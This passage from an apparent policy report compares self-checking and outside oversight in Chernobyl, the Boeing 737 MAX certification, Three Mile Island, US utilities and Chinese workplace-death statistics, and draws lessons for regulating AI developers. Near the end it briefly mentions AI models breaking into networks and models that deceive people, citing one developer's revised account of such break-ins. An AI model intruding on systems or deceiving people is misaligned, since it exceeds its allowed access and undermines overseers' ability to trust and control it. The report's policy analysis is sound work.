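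Soviet officials continued to withhold information after the explosion. At an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the rods. Foreign experts found the explanation plausible, and Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw only the next year, after Western analysts had suggested it. Yet within six weeks of the accident, the designers had announced technical fixes, including raising the minimum number of rods from 15 to 30, so they evidently knew how to make the reactor safer before the accident forced them to. Plants later installed redesigned rods and a separate emergency system that worked in under 2.5 seconds, according to what Soviet officials told the IAEA.

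### What Boeing kept from regulators and pilots

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient airliner from Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the plane toward the ground.

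The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the plane, but it delegated much of that work to Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who responded reported "undue pressure".

Much of what is known about their work comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". But many of its main findings rest on Boeing's own emails and records:

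| Date | What people at Boeing knew or did | Who didn't learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | The FAA, airlines and pilots |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification and training | The FAA, as far as the committee could find |
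| March 2016 | Managers made MCAS more powerful, and hours later Boeing asked to remove it from the pilots' manual | The FAA officials who approved the removal didn't know about the change |
| June 2016 | An authorized representative worried about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | The FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of sensor disagreement didn't work on most of the planes | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash |

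Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second result, and none reported it to the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents that recorded the result, so some of the worst omissions may have been legal.

Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million on that contract alone.

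On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll to 346.

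By March 12, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the plane. That evening the FAA said it still had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the plane the next afternoon, after Boeing showed officials evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths.

China's early decision to ground the 737 MAX shows that its regulator could act quickly on incomplete evidence. It is weaker evidence of how China would treat its own products, because the plane was American, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a competing airliner. But many countries without those motives also grounded the plane before the FAA did. None of them had led its certification, so they had less reason to defend it. This is an argument for letting foreign testers examine AI models too, before the American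 review ends.

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, with software that compared readings from both sensors and with simulator training for pilots. A law passed the next month required manufacturers to disclose more safety information and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Even after these reforms, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it.

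### Does independence matter more than ownership?

In all three cases, the people who knew most about the danger worked for the builder or its owner, and the people who most needed a warning were not fully warned. Ownership mainly affected where the pressure came from, which was the arms race for the weapons plants, production goals for the Soviet reactors, and competition with Airbus for Boeing. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a Boeing plant supervisor and retired naval officer, told a manager that the military would stop production over problems like those he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." But the military had not always stopped for such problems, as the Army had kept buying the Sergeant York gun while it was failing its tests.

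These similarities are good evidence that no type of owner can safely check its own work. They are weaker evidence that an independent checker would have succeeded, because none of the three builders had a strong one before its failure.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a counterexample, because the NRC was by then separate from the industry. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators had misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the private company that designed both reactors, urged the company to send new instructions to other plants. It hadn't done so when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. The NRC had looked into the Ohio incident and hadn't warned the other plants either. Much like the operators at Chernobyl later, those in Pennsylvania hadn't been told what an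 earlier accident had shown, even though a private company had designed their reactor and a separate agency regulated it.

The results were very different, partly because the American reactor's strong containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The AEC had required such buildings while it was still promoting nuclear power, so even a regulator with a conflict of interest can insist on an important precaution.

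The FAA also complicates the argument. Boeing didn't own the agency or pay its managers, yet the House committee found that those managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. By December 2018 the FAA had made its own estimate of future crashes, but it still didn't ground the plane. If the representatives inside Boeing had been more independent, the FAA would have had better information, but its leaders could still have failed to act on it.

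Ownership also affects how easily a builder can conceal its mistakes. A state builder can classify the evidence, as American and Soviet nuclear officials both did. Boeing also hid evidence but had no power to classify it. Congress obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others within 18 months of the second crash, while the fuller Soviet account of Chernobyl took almost five years. Much of that difference comes from the political system, since the United States had an elected opposition and a free press. But secrecy protected Rocky Flats, which was also in the United States, for decades.

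A state builder can also weaken its checker more directly than a private company can. The president, who directs the Energy Department, also nominates the safety board's members and can leave seats empty. A private company has to lobby the government for such favors. An independent checker is therefore harder to maintain when the government is the builder, which makes independence and ownership hard to separate.

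American history also makes it hard to separate the effects of ownership from those of outside oversight. After 1974, the power plants had an outside regulator and the weapons plants did not, but private companies owned most of the power plants. The weapons plants later gained a safety board while keeping the same owner, but the Cold War ended soon afterward and the pressure to produce fell.

The Boeing case shows why it matters who employs AI evaluators. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, they would be government staff. If Congress later saved money by letting companies appoint their own employees as evaluators, it would recreate the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. Evaluators would also need a duty to report bad results, since Boeing's representatives could often stay silent without breaking a rule.

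All of these cases are famous because something went wrong, which makes self-checking look worse than it may be on average. A plane whose engineers fix a sensor problem in time doesn't get an 18-month inquiry. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and more than a dozen other RBMK reactors never exploded. Investigators also knew the outcome of each case, so they could pick the one important warning out of thousands of routine messages. Studies that compare many nuclear plants reduce the selection bias because they include operators that never had a disaster.

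## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) uses the records of thousands of American power plants, hospitals and water utilities to test whether public owners are harder to regulate than private ones. The public and private facilities do similar work under the same environmental laws. The comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership than the case histories do, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state partners check both groups.

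### Public and private owners under the same regulator

Konisky and Teodoro expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, but a public manager has to win political support for higher rates or taxes. Penalties are also weaker against public agencies, because a regulator can rarely close one, and a fine takes money from the people the regulator is protecting. Public agencies may also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative cases over environmental rules at its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

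The air pollution sample covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, of which governments owned 532. The drinking water sample covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and governments owned almost nine in ten. Konisky and Teodoro used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The factors held constant included past violations, local poverty and unemployment, the state and the year.

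| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules during a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
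| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

These differences are smaller than they look. Public ownership raised a facility's yearly chance of violating air rules by about one percentage point. A violation the year before raised it by about 52 points, so a facility's own record predicted violations far better than its type of ownership did.

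The largest gap was in failures to test and report. Konisky and Teodoro consider these failures a better guide to the effect of ownership than health violations, which can result from river pollution that managers don't control. Testing and reporting failures also matter more for oversight, because a regulator that doesn't receive test results can't know whether the water is safe.

In the inspection model's example, a developer with a one-in-four chance of being fined would comply only if the fine exceeded $400 million. If public ownership cut that chance by 20 percent, to one in five, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. That difference is manageable, but how much fines hurt the people running a public agency could matter more, and the study counted fines without measuring this.

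The main threat to these conclusions is that ownership was not assigned at random. Public hospitals may serve poorer patients and have less money for repairs, and controlling for county data only partly corrects for these differences. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large air polluter to the sample, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger sample. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the result may not extend far beyond hospitals and power plants.

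An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its detailed results show several differences by ownership and broadly agree with theirs after accounting for the methods. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also cautioned against simplistic conclusions. These findings suggest that an outside regulator can oversee a public operator, though with somewhat more violations and somewhat fewer fines.

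### American reactors sold into competitive markets

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Most of the sellers already had private shareholders, and were called "public utilities" because state commissions regulated their prices. So although the sales are sometimes described as a move from public to private hands, they can show the effect of exposure to the market, not of state ownership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for safety both before and after the sales.

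The new owners earned money differently from regulated utilities. A regulated utility charged prices meant to cover its costs, so an idle reactor did limited damage to its profits. An independent producer is paid for the electricity it sells. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor brings in $960,000 a day and loses all of it during a shutdown. Its owner has a strong reason to prevent faults that would stop the reactor, but also a reason to postpone maintenance that requires stopping it. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected better management.

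Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same period. If emergency shutdowns fell by 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and by 0.3 at the rest, for example, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of 0.2, since the other 0.3 would probably have happened anyway. Hausman used several measures of safety and found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity. Bay Area Science's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, an abstract for a 2012 talk, had reported more cautiously that safety had not deteriorated and had improved in some cases.

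In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) replicated Hausman's analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on the replication in the same volume of the journal. An improvement that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that markets make reactors safer, but neither study found the decline in safety that critics of the plant sales had feared.

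Emergency shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety. Meltdowns are too rare to compare, so researchers count smaller events, but a plant could have fewer shutdowns because it is better run or because its staff tolerate more warning signs. The studies support the view that competition need not undermine safety where a separate regulator already oversees the industry, but they can't show how competition would have affected safety without the NRC.

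### Political connections and worker deaths in China

China once made its Ministry of Coal Industry responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe, the same conflicting jobs that Congress had given the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2001, the government put a separate agency, the State Administration of Work Safety, in charge of enforcement. Inspectors still weren't fully independent, because local safety boards did most of the enforcement and could come under pressure from local officials whose careers depended on economic growth. The agency recorded more than 83,000 workplace deaths in 2009.

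*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers publicly traded companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. It counts a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or a more senior official. Across the sample, 1,332 workers died.

Politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. After allowing for differences in size, industry, province and state ownership, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate was two to three times as high at connected companies. The pattern also appeared within companies as connected executives arrived and left. State ownership didn't explain the difference, so a private company with political connections could be as hard to oversee as one the government partly owned.

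The connections seem to have worked mainly by keeping inspectors away. Among companies that gained or lost a connection during the study, the press reported no major safety violations in years without a death while the companies were connected, compared with a rate of 4.6 percent while they were not. In years with a death, the rate was about 16 percent for both. The difference in years without a death rests on few cases and could be due to chance, but investors behaved as if connections had protected companies until a fatal accident. In the 30 trading days after such an accident, connected companies lost about 8 percent more of their market value than others.

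Companies choose their executives, so political connections may not have caused the difference in deaths. A company planning dangerous work might hire a former mayor to handle the consequences. Fisman and Wang doubt this explanation because, if it were true, investors would have expected connected companies to cope better after an accident. Connected companies might also report deaths differently, but the gap between them and other companies remained for accidents with at least three deaths, which are harder to hide.

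### Making promotion depend on safety

Some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which local officials and safety regulators couldn't advance unless they met safety targets. Guangdong was the first, in 2005, but 11 of the 31 provincial governments still had no such rule in mid-2014. In provinces that adopted one during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at connected companies and by 30 percent at other companies.

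Deaths were falling across the country at the time, so the rules can't explain the whole decline. It is more useful to compare the two groups of companies, and Fisman and Wang found that the extra deaths associated with connections almost disappeared once the rules were in force. Provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, so other factors could explain this result, but it held when the researchers allowed for separate trends in each province.

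This is encouraging for oversight under state direction, because the government improved results by changing what its regulators stood to lose, while the companies kept their owners and often their connected executives. Under the new rules, however, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to receive a pollution fine. They may have polluted less, but Fisman and Wang suspect they had begun using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

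### What a gap above the ceiling reveals

The provincial rules were part of a national program. From 2004, the central government gave each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year, which the province divided among its cities. Fisman and Wang examined the ceilings in a second study, which Fisman discussed in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). Reported deaths were often just below the ceiling and seldom just above it.

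For example, suppose 60 annual reports from provinces with a ceiling of 100 deaths all give totals between 96 and 105. Luck largely determines the last few deaths in a year, so about 30 reports should be at or below the ceiling and about 30 above it. If 50 are at or below it and only ten above, officials have probably lowered the totals in about 20 reports to meet the ceiling. Better safety would lower totals generally, but it wouldn't normally cause a sudden drop in the number of reports at 101.

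Part of such a gap could have an innocent explanation. A province that has recorded 99 deaths by December could close its most dangerous mines until January, which would save lives and also keep the total under the ceiling. Monthly production records might help separate the two explanations, since a real closure would reduce output.

The gap is also a poor measure of how many deaths officials hid. In the example, officials who lower a report from an average of 103 to 100 hide three deaths. Twenty such reports would leave out 60 deaths out of roughly 6,000, or 1 percent, so there could have been a large, real improvement even if cheating near the ceiling was widespread. But the method can't detect a province where officials hide half the deaths and report a total far below the ceiling.

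Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, looked for deeper manipulation in records of 13,350 fatal accidents between July 2000 and the end of 2005. Liu compared changes in provinces that the ceiling affected with changes in a control group. The ceiling reduced reported deaths by 33.8 percent and accidents by 29.4 percent, but the decline came entirely from sectors in which other officials couldn't easily observe the accidents. Liu argues that officials compete for promotion, so they have reason to expose a rival's false figures when they can see the accidents themselves. Local officials apparently hid deaths where their rivals couldn't see them.

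The figures leave more doubt than that conclusion suggests. In the most demanding analysis, Liu estimated that deaths outside road transport fell by about 42 percent, but the estimate for road deaths was so imprecise that it was consistent with anything from a fall of nearly half to an almost fivefold rise. A real safety campaign might also work better in mines than on roads, because an official can close a mine more easily than change how people drive. Liu's monthly results were mixed too, perhaps because many months had no data.

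### The fall in Chinese coal-mine deaths

The long-term decline is harder to explain by manipulation alone. Official statistics recorded 6,995 coal-mine deaths in 2002 and 333 in 2018, although coal production more than doubled. If the 2002 figure was complete and just as many miners died in 2018, officials would have had to hide about 95 percent of the 2018 deaths. Even if they hid half, the true total would have fallen by about 90 percent. Any deaths hidden in 2002 would make the decline larger.

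Deaths also fell because the government closed thousands of small mines and the remaining ones used more machinery and fewer workers underground. These measures still count in favor of state direction, since a government that can close unsafe mines over their owners' objections has an advantage in safety. Beijing dropped the national ceilings in 2016 without explaining why, and deaths continued to fall.

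Across all industries, the improvement was smaller and less certain. The labor rights group China Labour Bulletin notes that officially recorded work deaths fell from more than 100,000 a year in the mid-2000s to 38,000 in 2017. It accepts that safety improved but warns that the figures omit some dangers, including new ones in informal work. If officials had hidden half of the deaths in 2017, the true total would have been 76,000, still about a quarter lower than in the mid-2000s.

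Who controlled the inspectors also mattered. Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie found that death rates in coal mines were higher when regulation was decentralized, apparently because local officials were more willing to collude with mines. Their finding supports central control over inspections, which a country can have whether its mines are public or private. Together with the promotion rules, it suggests that a determined national government can make local regulators stricter, though a government that wants coal more than safety could use the same control to make them more lenient.

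### Which incentives carry over to AI

Frontier AI lacks the known hazards and long accident records of these industries, so the percentages in the studies can't be used to forecast outcomes for AI developers. Some of the incentives behind those results probably still apply.

For the reasons Konisky and Teodoro describe, a regulator would find it hard to punish a government AI project. They write that the EPA could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business, and a safety agency would have as much trouble closing a national AI laboratory that the military relied on. But a leading private developer might also be hard to close, because the United States has only a few leading AI companies and its security agencies want their models. If regulators closed one of the 2,756 private power plants in the study, by contrast, others could usually supply the electricity. Private ownership may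 therefore do less to make AI easier to regulate than it does for hospitals and water utilities.

Political connections could protect an AI developer in either country. An American company with friends in the White House might avoid an inspection, just as a Chinese company with friends in a provincial office might. Connections seemed to stop protecting companies after a fatal accident, which gave regulators a chance to prevent another at the same company. That timing is especially worrying for AI, because if the first serious accident were very large, a regulator that became strict only afterward would be too late.

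Officials judged on a number would also have a reason to manipulate it, and numbers about AI are easier to manipulate than death counts. People may hide a death, but they seldom disagree about whether it happened. Whether a model's behavior counts as a safety incident can depend on how the developer interprets it, as Anthropic showed when it revised its account of its models' break-ins within two months. Officials who were promoted for keeping AI incidents low might encourage developers to choose the milder interpretation.

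Liu's argument suggests that judging officials on facts others can check would be a partial remedy. If a model enters a company's network, the company can report the intrusion independently. Outside testers can record when they received a model and whether they had enough time to test it. A developer's own estimate of how often its model deceives people has no such independent check.

Career incentives for regulators also look useful if they are tied to required testing rather than to harm. An official could lose a promotion for approving a model without the required tests, whether or not anyone was harmed. This would avoid rewarding luck, but it would work only if the tests were good.

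The incentive that may have protected nuclear safety after the sales applies poorly to AI. A fault that shuts down a reactor costs its owner money immediately. But a model that can help someone design a pathogen may otherwise work perfectly and keep earning revenue, and most of the harm from misuse would fall on people who aren't customers. Competition gives AI companies a similar reason to fix unreliable products, and perhaps to prevent their own agents from damaging a customer's files, but much less reason to look for dangers that don't stop the product from working.

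China's death ceilings depended on frequent accidents, but AI catastrophes are fortunately infrequent. Suppose better oversight cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82 to 90 percent, so a government could halve the risk and have almost no evidence of it in the accident record.

Failures to test and report are easier to count, and American water utilities averaged 0.69 of them a year. Regulators could keep similar records for AI developers, such as missing test results or late incident reports, but a statistical comparison would still need far more developers than exist. If five private developers averaged one failure a year each, a 29 percent gap would mean five failures in that group and between six and seven among five public developers, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.
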